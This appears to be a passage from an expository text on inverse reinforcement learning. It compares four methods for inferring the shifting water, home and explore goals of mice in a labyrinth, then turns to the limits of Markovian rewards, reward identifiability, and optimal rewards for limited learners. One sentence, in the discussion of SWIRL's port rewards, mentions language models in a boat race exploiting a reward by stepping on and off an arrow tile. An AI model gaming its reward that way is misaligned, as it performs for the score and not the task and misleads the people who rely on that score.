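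Finally, the program compares these predictions with what the mice did, adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices more probable, and starts again. Suppose a mouse at a single junction with a dead end on each side went left 8 times out of 10. If the rewards at the two ends are equal, the model predicts a probability of 0.5 for each side. The fit is best when the reward on the left is higher by log 4, or 1.39 (ignoring discounting), because the model then predicts a probability of 0.8 for going left. Only the difference between the rewards affects the prediction, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed for this kind of reason.

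The assumption also makes the method treat mistakes as preferences. It can't distinguish a mouse that takes a wrong turn because it has forgotten the route from one that doesn't much care for water. The method is therefore most reliable with animals that already know the maze.

### When one goal gives way to another

A fixed reward for each node cannot describe a trip to the port and back. At the same junction, the mouse turns towards the port before drinking and towards the exit afterwards. A model whose reward depends only on the current node predicts the same mixture of turns both times. The reward therefore has to change during the trip, and the four methods differ mainly in what makes it change.

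In dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, or DIRL, the reward changes with time. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe the reward at time t as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps":

r_t(s) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …

Each map u is a table with one number for each of the 127 nodes. The weights α change from second to second, and the method favours small changes, on the grounds that thirst and fatigue develop slowly compared with single decisions. The program, which contains no neural network, alternates between adjusting the maps with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights with the maps fixed.

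One set of weights has to fit every run, so the runs need to resemble each other. Ashwood and colleagues grouped the runs by similarity and kept the largest group. For the thirsty mice, this left 200 runs out of more than a thousand. It also removed roughly the first 25 runs of each animal, when it was still learning. Of the 200 runs, 199 reached the port within eight steps, so the data contained little of the exploration that filled most of the night.

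Ashwood and colleagues also fitted two rewards that stay fixed over time. One was a table, and the other was a three-layer neural network that outputs the reward of each node. Both predicted held-out runs far worse than DIRL did. Even a network that can represent any reward map of the maze cannot account for a mouse turning round after drinking, because the map stays the same after the mouse drinks.

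Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, propose that goals switch abruptly. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), divides each run into stretches, each governed by one of several "intentions" with its own reward. The probability of switching from one intention to another is fixed at every step, regardless of the mouse's location or past actions. The method alternates between estimating which intention was active at each step and recomputing each intention's reward from the steps that probably belong to it.

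The method recomputes the reward directly from the choice probabilities. If a mouse with a given intention goes left at a junction 60 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent, the formula for choice probabilities implies that the Q for left exceeds the Q for right by log 2, or 0.69. Subtracting from each Q the discounted value of the node that the action leads to leaves the difference in reward. Solving a set of linear equations does this for all the actions at a node at once. The result for each intention is a table with one number for each node and action. With 127 nodes and four actions (left, right, reverse and stay), each table has 508 numbers. The labyrinth analysis again uses no neural network.

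HIQL predicted held-out choices from the same 200 runs better than DIRL, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that discrete steps may describe the animals' changes of goal better than a smooth curve. However, HIQL's advantage may not come from the switching, because its tables are also more flexible and can reward an action as well as a place. In a simulated grid, HIQL also did better than DIRL when both methods had only one intention and so could not switch.

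*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the probability of switching goals depend on the mouse's location, so that arriving at the port can itself bring about a switch. This describes a mouse that has just had a drink better than a fixed probability does. The paper's model, SWIRL, also makes the reward depend on both the previous and current nodes, which matters because the port gives water only to a mouse that has been away for a while. Each goal then has a reward for each of the 127 × 127 = 16,129 pairs of nodes, few enough to list in full. Ke and colleagues did not select similar runs. They cut the thirsty mice's recordings, including exploration, into 238 stretches of 500 steps and assumed that the mice acted optimally for whatever reward was guiding them.

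Two nodes of history are too few to capture a mouse's thirst if it depends on how often the mouse has drunk in the past few minutes. Listing longer histories quickly becomes impractical, because each additional node multiplies the number of combinations by 127. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM; Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) instead uses a recurrent neural network, which reads a run step by step and keeps a running summary of it. At each step, the network outputs a weight for each intention. Each intention's reward is a table of 508 numbers, which the program solves for in the same way as in HIQL. With three intentions, the rewards take up 1,524 numbers, compared with about 50,000 adjustable numbers in the network. Most of PRISM's flexibility therefore goes into deciding which intention applies, and the network never computes a reward.

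| Method | What the reward depends on | What changes the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DIRL | Present node | Time since the start of the run |
| HIQL | Present node and action | Chance, with fixed probabilities |
| SWIRL | Present and previous node | Chance, with probabilities that depend on the present node |
| PRISM | Present node and action | A recurrent network's summary of the run |

### How well the rewards predict choices

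All four papers test their models on recordings that were not used for fitting. The score is the average log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each action the mouse took, averaged over all steps. A perfect score is 0. Sheng and colleagues report −0.65 for PRISM with three intentions and −0.73 for SWIRL on the same data. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 per choice. (With logarithms to base 2, they would be 0.64 and 0.60.) A random choice among the four actions would give 0.25. The difference between the two models is small for one choice, but over ten choices PRISM gives the mouse's actual path about 2.2 times the probability that SWIRL does.

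Sheng and colleagues also varied the number of intentions:

| Intentions in PRISM | Held-out log-likelihood | Probability per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −0.760 | 0.47 |
| 3 | −0.646 | 0.52 |
| 4 | −0.587 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −0.546 | 0.58 |
| 6 | −0.521 | 0.59 |

The comparison with SWIRL may overstate PRISM's advantage. In the labyrinth, PRISM's network receives the mouse's present node and also its present action, which the model is supposed to predict. If the mouse goes left 90 per cent of the time under one intention and right 90 per cent of the time under another, the network can select whichever intention matches the action it was given. It would score 0.9 either way, although a valid forecast could not give both actions a probability of 0.9. If the published score uses the network's intention weights, as the model's equations suggest, part of PRISM's lead could come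 from this. The same effect would help explain why more intentions always improve the fit. SWIRL's switching probabilities depend on the previous goal and the mouse's location, so they do not have this problem.

A second difficulty is that a model can predict mice fairly well without any rewards. Rosenberg and colleagues' best model counted what each mouse did after each recent sequence of nodes, typically about four nodes long. It left 1.24 bits of uncertainty per choice, equivalent to a probability of 0.42, and they invited others to improve on this. The figure is lower than PRISM's 0.52, but the two aren't directly comparable. Rosenberg's covers only junctions during exploration, the hardest part of the data, while the reward models are also scored on easy steps, such as turning round at a dead end or running straight to the water. A random walker would spend about a quarter of its steps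 leaving dead ends. If a quarter of the steps were certain, the counting model's average over all steps would rise to 0.53.

The four papers mainly compare reward models with each other or with random choice. These comparisons show that changing rewards predict better than fixed ones, but they do not show whether rewards of any kind predict a wandering mouse's movements better than its recent turns do.

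### Water, home and "explore"

For the thirsty mice, DIRL produced two maps, one with a large reward at the water port and one with a large reward at home. The weight on the water map started high and fell, and after about six seconds home was more rewarding than the port. HIQL found a matching pair of intentions, which Zhu and colleagues call "thirsty" and "tired", and the mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than the reverse. SWIRL and PRISM, which were fitted to the longer recordings, found water and home goals and a third, "explore".

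Other evidence supports the first two goals. Thirsty mice learned to reach the port directly from distant parts of the maze as well as from the entrance. Most of the mice also took the direct path home on their first return to the exit, starting from a dead end as deep in the maze as possible. The labels are still approximate, because SWIRL's home map rewards the junction nearest the entrance, which mice also pass through on their way from one half of the maze to the other.

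SWIRL's values at the port show how an inferred reward can treat a means as if it were a goal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they are 1.0 for arriving at the port, 0.7 for staying there and 0.9 for leaving. Ke and colleagues explain the high reward for leaving by the 90-second pause. But a mouse presumably leaves because the port has closed, not because it values leaving. The model's state does not include a timer, so the model can only account for this by making leaving itself rewarding.

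An agent that maximised this water reward alone could earn 1.9 every two steps by hopping in and out of the port, but only 1.4 by staying put. Stepping on and off an arrow tile in the language models' boat race exploits the reward in the same way. In the full model, stretches with the water goal consistently end with a visit to the port, so the change of goal prevents the hopping, and the reward makes sense only together with the rule for switching goals.

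"Explore" is harder to interpret. SWIRL's explore map rewards areas other than the first junction and the port, which its other two maps cover. PRISM's explore intention has no dominant target, and its preferred actions are spread over the outer nodes with lower confidence. DIRL also produced an "explore" map for the mice with water in their cage, but its value is highest at a node near home and very low at home itself, so "leaving home" describes the map at least as well as "explore" does.

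Habits of movement could produce maps like these without any goal. Rosenberg and colleagues found that mice tend to keep going forwards, to alternate left and right turns, and to turn off a straight corridor slightly more often than chance would predict. They simulated a walker with only these biases, expressed in four numbers, and it searched about 87 per cent as efficiently as the mice. The ratio of visits to the outermost dead ends to visits to the innermost ones was 2.20 for the mice without water in the maze and 1.97 for their simulated counterparts, even though nothing about the outer dead ends attracted the simulated walkers. A method that explains behaviour only by the rewards of places would have to account for the difference by giving the outer dead ends more reward.

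A patrolling mouse may also want to visit places it has not checked lately. A fixed reward map of the maze cannot represent that goal, because the attractive places change with every visit, and a memory of two nodes is too short to represent it. Ke and colleagues found that versions of SWIRL with a memory of three or four nodes predicted the mice's behavior even better. These versions divided the recordings into almost the same stretches, so the longer memory did not reveal a new goal.

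### Choices the analyst makes

The number of goals inferred for a mouse depends partly on the researchers' choices. Ashwood and colleagues kept two maps for the thirsty mice because a third repeated the water map. Zhu and colleagues also chose two intentions, using a score that penalises extra parameters. They regard the number as a way for researchers to set the level of abstraction that suits their question. Ke and colleagues tried two to five goals and found that three fitted best. In PRISM, six intentions predicted better than three, but Sheng and colleagues kept three because the gains were slowing and three allowed a direct comparison with SWIRL. They also reasoned that the task has two explicit events, drinking and going home, and that the third intention corresponds to exploration.

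Different selections of data explain some of the disagreement. DIRL and HIQL were very unlikely to find an explore goal in 200 runs in which thirsty mice nearly always went straight to the water.

The analyst's choices also affect how neat the inferred goals look. Sheng and colleagues penalized rapid changes of intention in the labyrinth, though not in their other experiments. This penalty makes the stretches assigned to a single intention longer and more coherent, whatever the mouse is doing. SWIRL produced stretches of reasonable length without such a penalty, which is better evidence that the mice keep to a goal for some time.

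The choice of discount factor also affects the size of the inferred rewards. Ashwood and colleagues used 0.7 for the thirsty mice, after trying several values, while Sheng and colleagues used 0.97. At 0.7, a reward six steps away counts for 12 per cent of its full amount, and at 0.97 for 83 per cent. A large reward at the port with heavy discounting can produce much the same run to it as a smaller reward with light discounting. The rewards inferred by the two methods are therefore not comparable measures of how much a mouse wants water.

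### Checking a reward that nobody knows

Researchers can't observe a mouse's true reward, so they first test their methods on simulated animals whose rewards they have set. DIRL recovered both the maps and the changing weights in a small grid and in a simulated labyrinth. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, infer rewards from recurring elements of movement. They also began with a simulated grid, where they knew the rewards of nine tasks, before turning to mice.

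Such simulations show that a method works when its assumptions are true. They also show that a model can predict behaviour well and still infer the wrong reward, which matters because only the predictions can be checked with real mice. In Ke and colleagues' grid, all four versions of their switching model predicted behaviour better than a fixed reward did, but only the full version recovered the true rewards accurately. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that grows frustrated at barriers and eventually gives up. PRISM predicted the agent's actions best, but a single fixed reward was slightly closer to the true values for one of its two goals, with an error of 2.06 against 2.40.

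Brain recordings could provide an independent check, because dopamine neurons carry signals related to reward. The labyrinth study recorded only video, but another data set includes dopamine measurements from mice wandering in an empty arena. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 between the average reward inferred from these animals' behaviour and their average dopamine level. Ke and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 for two of five goals in the same data. These relationships are real but fairly weak, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation. Dopamine also does not measure reward directly, so even a correct model would not be expected to match it perfectly.

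Another way to check a reward, a version of the retraining test, is to see how a simulated mouse behaves with it. Ashwood and colleagues did this for DIRL. Of 200 simulated runs, 191 reached the port within eight steps, compared with 199 of the 200 real ones. No simulated run did so with either fixed reward, the table or the neural network. This is stronger evidence than a good log-likelihood, because small errors could have accumulated over a run and did not. But the runs were short, the maze was the same, and the fitted weights set when the simulated mouse lost interest in water. The program also calculated the best behaviour directly instead of training a new agent.

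The papers on HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM evaluate their labyrinth results mainly by held-out predictions and by whether the maps and stretches make sense. More recently, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) went further with data from other animals in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*. They inferred rewards from mice hunting crickets and from mice learning a labyrinth with cues, and their models generated extended behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance.

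A stricter test would change the maze, as Rosenberg and colleagues did in their original experiment. To learn whether mice found the port by following scent marks or other cues attached to the maze, they rotated it by 180 degrees after four mice had learned the route, so that any such trail now led to the wrong dead end. Three of the mice went to the port before visiting the wrong dead end, and the fourth went to the wrong one once and then to the port. Before the rotation, the mice would have made the same runs whether or not they were following such cues. Moving the port or blocking a corridor could similarly separate a reward for water from a reward for particular turns.

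The best-supported result so far is that a thirsty mouse on a short trip has water as its first goal and home as its second. This result fits held-out choices and, in DIRL's simulation, passes a limited version of the retraining test. The ranking test cannot be applied because nobody knows how a mouse would rank behaviours it has not shown. SWIRL and PRISM extend the fit to whole nights and add a plausible account of when goals change. They give exploration, which took up most of the animals' time, its own category, but do not yet provide good evidence of what the mice were trying to achieve by exploring.

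## Goals no reward can express and rewards no data can single out

The mice's "explore" goal is hard to pin down because of two general problems. The first is expressiveness. Some goals correspond to no reward function of the usual kind, whether a designer writes it or a network learns it. The second is identifiability. Even an unlimited amount of the available kind of data may not single out one reward function.

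### Two rooms and two buttons

Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, cannot express some tasks. The simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state.

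For example, a robot might go back and forth between a kitchen and a hall forever. Each room has a red and a blue button, and the robot presses one of them on every visit. It may press red in the kitchen and blue in the hall, or the reverse, but it must not press the same colour in both rooms.

Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Let K_red be the total discounted reward for pressing red on every visit to the kitchen, and define K_blue, H_red and H_blue in the same way. The buttons do not affect where the robot goes, so the return of each policy is simply a kitchen total plus a hall total. If M is the highest possible return, then

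K_red + H_blue = M and K_blue + H_red = M

Adding the two equations and regrouping the terms gives

(K_red + H_red) + (K_blue + H_blue) = 2M

The brackets hold the returns of the two unacceptable policies. Neither return can be more than M, so both must equal M, and the unacceptable policies are optimal too.

Letting one acceptable policy earn a little more than the other doesn't help. Red-blue beats red-red only if blue earns more than red in the hall, and blue-red beats blue-blue only if red earns more than blue there, so no reward can satisfy both conditions. The looser standard does make some other tasks expressible. If the only forbidden policy is to press blue in both rooms, no reward makes the other three tie for best while blue-blue earns less, but a reward of 1 for each red press ranks all three above it.

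Abel and colleagues give another example, a robot on a grid that may go in any direction but must always keep to the same one. Its state records only its position, so the reward cannot depend on whether a move matches the previous one. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

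If an environment is finite and fully known, a designer can check in advance whether any reward expresses a given task. An algorithm for this treats the rewards as unknowns in a set of linear constraints. All acceptable policies must earn the same return, and any unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action must earn less. The algorithm either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The result may not carry over to other environments, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

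One solution is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markovian rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the robot, one reward could count red presses and another blue presses, and a policy would be acceptable if both totals were above zero.

### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study three families of goals that are more practical than the artificial one of pressing buttons in different colours. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including imperfect ones, because training on a hard task rarely finds the best policy. If only a single best policy mattered, a designer could give a reward of 1 for each action that policy takes and 0 for every other action.

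Goals in the first family involve several objectives. For example, a relief robot might deliver one unit of food or water a day for ten days, with the goal of making the smaller of the two expected totals as large as possible. Ignoring discounting, delivering only food gives totals of 10 and 0, and delivering only water gives 0 and 10. Tossing a coin every day gives 5 and 5 on average, which is better than either. If the robot gets a reward of f for each unit of food and w for each unit of water, the three policies earn 10f, 10w and 5f + 5w. The coin toss earns the average of the other two, so it cannot earn more than both.

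Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markovian reward ranks policies correctly for a multi-objective goal, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Many ordinary instructions therefore have no matching reward, apart from degenerate cases. Examples are "put safety first and use speed only to break ties" and "be as fast as possible, provided that at least 95 per cent of runs succeed". The designers of the marble-labyrinth robot could have penalised falls and adjusted the penalty until the trained robot met such a threshold, but no penalty would rank all the less successful robots in the order that instruction requires.

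The second family of goals involves risk. A person might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this preference with a curve that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root, which scores the certain option 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. To build this into a reward function, the designer would need rewards at each step that add up to the square root of the original total. The first unit would have to earn 1 and the second only 0.41, so the same event would need a different reward depending on what the agent had already collected. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, a new reward that ranks every possible path in the same order as the old one can only rescale the old return or shift it by a constant, which rules out taking its square root.

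Some environments are exceptions. If the environment branches like a tree, with only one path to each state, the designer can work out from the state how much the agent has collected and assign rewards accordingly. However, the designer needs to know the whole tree, and these rewards may fail in any other environment.

The third family, modal goals, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. In a particular building, a designer could list the rooms behind one-way doors and penalise entering them, but the list would be wrong if somebody rehung a door. Their theorem has the same two parts: every modal goal has a suitable ordinary reward in each fixed environment, but no single reward suits all environments unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible. Such goals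 are useful when a simulation is slightly inaccurate, because a robot that avoids places from which it could quickly get into danger has a margin for error.

Specialised algorithms can train agents on goals from all three families. The difficulty is in compressing these goals into one number per step. Making a reward network more flexible does not remove this difficulty, because the proofs cover every function of the present state and action, and most reward-learning methods fit a function of this kind. If the people who provide the comparisons care about thresholds or dislike risk, the best-fitting network will misrepresent their preferences however many comparisons they make. Skalse and Abate leave open how much worse an agent can perform when trained on such an approximation.

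### What memory restores

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards that are Markovian in the environment's own state space. The designer can enlarge that space. If the robot's state also records the last button it pressed, a reward of 1 for each change of colour solves the two-room task. Both acceptable policies earn this reward at every step after the first, and a robot that repeats a colour earns less.

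Memory can also let a reward function express aversion to risk. If the state includes the total collected so far, the reward at each step can be the increase in the square root of that total. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the square root of the final total, as required.

Adding memory to the state makes the learning problem larger. Recording the last colour only doubles the number of states, but a running total can take a great many values, and the agent has to learn what to do at each one. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. The models of mouse behaviour had the same problem. A recurrent network can avoid it, but must learn from data which parts of the past matter.

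Some goals cannot be expressed even by a reward with a perfect memory of the past. Suppose the relief robot tosses a coin on the first day and then delivers only food or only water. Its expected totals are again 5 and 5, so the goal ranks this policy above both always delivering food and always delivering water. But under any reward, with or without memory, its expected return is the average of the other two policies' returns, so it cannot exceed both. (A designer may well decide that the goal was badly chosen, since every actual run lacks one of the two supplies.) A record of the past does not help with modal goals either, unless it also specifies what is still possible.

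### Rewards that behave alike

Suppose a suitable reward does exist and the task is to infer it from behaviour. Someone watches an agent walk down the corridor from cell 0 to the exit in cell 4. A reward of 10 for the exit explains the walk, but so does a reward of 1, a penalty of 1 for every step before the exit, or a reward for each press of the "right" button. A reward of 0 for everything also explains it, because all behaviours are then equally good.

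Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the full set of such rewards in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A reward belongs to this set if, in every state, it makes the observed action worth at least as much as each alternative. For a fixed policy, these values are weighted sums of the rewards, so each comparison is a linear inequality. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a region that always includes the all-zero reward.

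The kind of data determines what else the region contains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out, for several kinds of data, which changes to a reward cannot be detected even with unlimited data. The table gives some of the results. Noisy demonstrators choose better actions more often but not always, as in the mouse studies, and noisy comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In both cases the learner knows how noisy the choices are.

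| Change to the reward | Perfect demonstrations | Noisy demonstrations | Noisy comparisons of fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything by 2 | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Make an inferior action even worse | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Add a potential-based bonus | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| Move reward between chance outcomes of one action | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| Change the reward for impossible steps | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

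Adding a constant to the reward at every step is also harmless if the process never ends. The corridor task ends at the exit, so the constant can make staying better than leaving. With an extra 5 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the exit earns about 24.5, while pacing forever earns 50.

Noisy judgements reveal more than perfect ones. If someone always picks the better of two fragments, their choices show only the order, but if they pick the better one 88 per cent of the time, the frequency also shows how much better it is. The size of the difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Knowing that 11 is better than 5 and 5 is better than 0 does not settle whether an even chance of 11 or 0 is better than a certain 5. The result requires people to make mistakes in exactly the assumed pattern, and it requires comparisons between fragments of all lengths, including empty ones.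 Skalse and colleagues caution that real data are finite and that people rarely fit the assumed pattern.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the only aim is to train an optimal agent in the same environment. For almost all the data sources that Skalse and colleagues analysed, every reward that fits unlimited data leads to an optimal policy. The main exception is perfect comparisons, for the reason just given.

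This protection disappears when the environment changes. Suppose a button sends the agent to room A or room B with equal probability. One reward function gives 5 for either room, and another gives 100 for A and −90 for B. Both average 5, so no demonstration in this environment can distinguish them. If a repair makes the button always lead to A, pressing it is worth 5 under the first reward function and 100 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones, an action's average learned reward could be anything. The theorem applies to rewards that depend on where an action leads, so rewards that depend only on the current state and action avoid this particular problem.

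### Choosing a more revealing maze

If behaviour in one environment is consistent with several rewards, behaviour in a second may rule some of them out. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of ambiguity. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding the same constant to it in every state leaves behaviour unchanged in all the environments they consider, so they treat this as a change of units. The remaining ambiguity arises because a particular experiment is not informative enough, and better experiments can reduce it.

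They illustrate this with a walled grid in which an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x, sometimes passing through a square y. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps y is rewarding too and the agent chooses routes through it when they are no longer than the alternatives. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding. In another maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the discount factor were 0.8, choosing y at exactly 4 steps over x at exactly 11 would mean that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of what x is worth.

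An experimenter who could set every transition would need very few experiments to infer an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh first pair off the states and let the agent stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. Each experiment halves the candidates for the best state, so seven are enough for 127 states, the number in the mouse labyrinth. A similar search finds the worst state. The experimenter then lets the agent choose, in every other state, between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Ten rounds of halving the range of odds would determine all the remaining rewards to within about a thousandth of the difference between the worst and best rewards.

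An experimenter can move the walls of a maze but can't make it teleport a mouse with chosen probabilities. In simulated 10 × 10 mazes, Amin and Singh gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest 0. On average, even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on its worst square. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible proved effective at identifying the reward.

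Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose mazes by how much reward would be lost because of the remaining uncertainty about the goal. Suppose a goal worth 10 is equally likely to be on the left or on the right. If the only path passes both places, not knowing the goal's location makes no difference to the reward. If the path forks and there is time for only one branch, even the best policy earns 5 less on average than it would if the location were known. The method therefore chooses the fork and records which branch the expert takes. It would not choose a maze that walls off both places over the fork, because knowing the goal's location would not increase the reward there.

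In their main illustration, an expert goes to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze the expert visits the same goal every time, so more demonstrations would never reveal the other two. After three demonstrations, each in a newly redesigned maze, the method had located all three goals and most of the lava. Kleine Buening and colleagues also adapted the approach to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network supplies the reward, and found that the learned rewards worked better when the environment changed. They prove that once the expected loss is zero in every available maze, the average of the remaining candidate rewards gives an optimal policy in all of them. That average would pass the retraining test in those mazes, but not outside them.

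### One behaviour and opposite desires

These methods assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, and assume that only the behaviour is observable.

Three explanations fit equally well when a mouse runs to the water port. The mouse may value water and choose its actions well. It may hate water and be perfectly anti-rational, always doing what is worst by its own standards. Or its reward may be 0 everywhere, and its planner may produce runs to the port whatever the reward is. All three predict the same action at every junction in this maze and every other, so redesigning the maze cannot separate them. But someone who wanted to help the mouse would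 bring water in the first case, take it away in the second and do nothing in the third.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair of planner and reward determines the behaviour, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to output the behaviour, and no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The indifferent agent is close to this minimum because its description consists of the behaviour plus a reward of 0. The anti-rational agent is about as simple as the rational one because they differ by only two minus signs.

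They also argue that the correct description of a person is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct description would have to include such details, which a description of the indifferent agent can omit because that agent makes no mistakes.

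This last step is weaker than the rest. A correct description of a person is surely complicated, but so is the person's behaviour, and the simplest way to generate that behaviour might be a planner pursuing the person's real goals. The degenerate descriptions would then be slightly longer. The same argument might also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, since a single "law" listing every event could describe the physical world, yet physicists find simplicity useful. The comparison is imperfect, though, because two theories that agree about every possible experiment are equally useful for prediction, whereas a reward and its negative call for opposite help. A difference of two minus signs is also too small to decide between them, since it could disappear in a programming language where minimising is as basic as maximising.

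Perfect anti-rationality is easy to rule out by assumption, but more ordinary ambiguities would remain. A smoker may value smoking, or may want to stop but lack the willpower, and the second account fits the behavior as well as the first if the planner has the right weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about one another's motives. The mouse studies also relied on such an assumption, that the animals mostly chose the better option.

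### When mistakes help

Wrong assumptions about people's mistakes can harm reward inference more than the mistakes themselves do. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known rewards and known biases, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. A program inferred each person's reward from their behaviour. When it treated biased people as rational apart from random noise, its inference could be worse than its initial guess.

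When the program had the correct model of the bias, it often learned more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. In one set of tests, it had to pick the correct reward from 64 possibilities in small random environments. With enough data, every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses improved the inference at some strength. Chan and colleagues explain this with two drivers who have to merge into a lane. Rational drivers merge in the same way whether or not they care much about speed, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. Short-sighted drivers start to overtake if they want speed and stay in the lane if they don't. Similarly, noisy comparisons are informative because the pattern of errors varies with the reward.

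Nobody knows a real person's exact biases, but Chan and colleagues found some evidence that modeling the right type of bias, with only roughly the right strength, still gives better results than assuming noisy rationality. They used simulated people because a test on real ones would require knowing their true rewards, which an experimenter could learn only by making assumptions about the same biases.

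## Reward networks learned over many lifetimes of an agent

Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because the observer does not know the goal. A designer who can measure success with an outside score can instead use the inner and outer loops described earlier to search for the reward function whose newly trained agents score highest. When an agent has limited time or abilities, a reward function that differs from the score often works better than the score itself.

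### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put this idea formally and borrowed their terms from evolution. They take one type of agent, a set of reward functions it could have, and a range of environments it could be born into. An agent with reward function r learns throughout its life in one environment, which produces a history h. A fitness function F gives this history a score. The optimal reward function is

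r* = the r with the highest average F(h)

where the average covers all the environments and all the chance events of a life. Fitness paid out step by step is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward can never do worse than fitness itself.

Their first example is a food-and-water grid almost identical to the one Booth and colleagues later used, with steps without hunger as the measure of fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions on lives of 75,000 steps, and this one did best:

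| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses an extra 0.04 of reward per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one had some penalty of this kind, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. With larger ones, agents drank so often that they ate too little. The best reward function also avoids a mistake made by one of Booth and colleagues' participants, who gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. It gives −0.01 per step in that state, so an agent gains nothing by staying at the water.

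An agent with unlimited time would discover that water leads to food. But fitness is measured over the whole life, including early mistakes, so a reward that speeds up learning has an advantage. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policy is best in an endless task, but it can still affect fitness. Rewards that gave exactly 0 for hunger did very poorly, probably because the agents start with value estimates close to 0. If every hungry step gives a small negative reward, whatever an agent has already tried looks worse than what it hasn't, so it explores.

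Some limitations do not go away with more learning. Singh, Lewis and colleagues gave an example in a longer paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A worm lies at the end of one of three short corridors, and the agent cannot see it without going there. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent plans with a model built from its own experience, but the model has no memory of recent events, so it predicts food wherever the agent has eaten before.

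| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 for each worm | 1.1 |
| 0 for everything, so that the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and a bonus of 1 − 1/c at 0.989, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earns no bonus, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9 before weighting. This makes the agent patrol the corridors, much as the mice patrolled their labyrinth. A potential-based bonus could not have done this, because it doesn't change which policy is best under the agent's faulty model, and that policy gets stuck.

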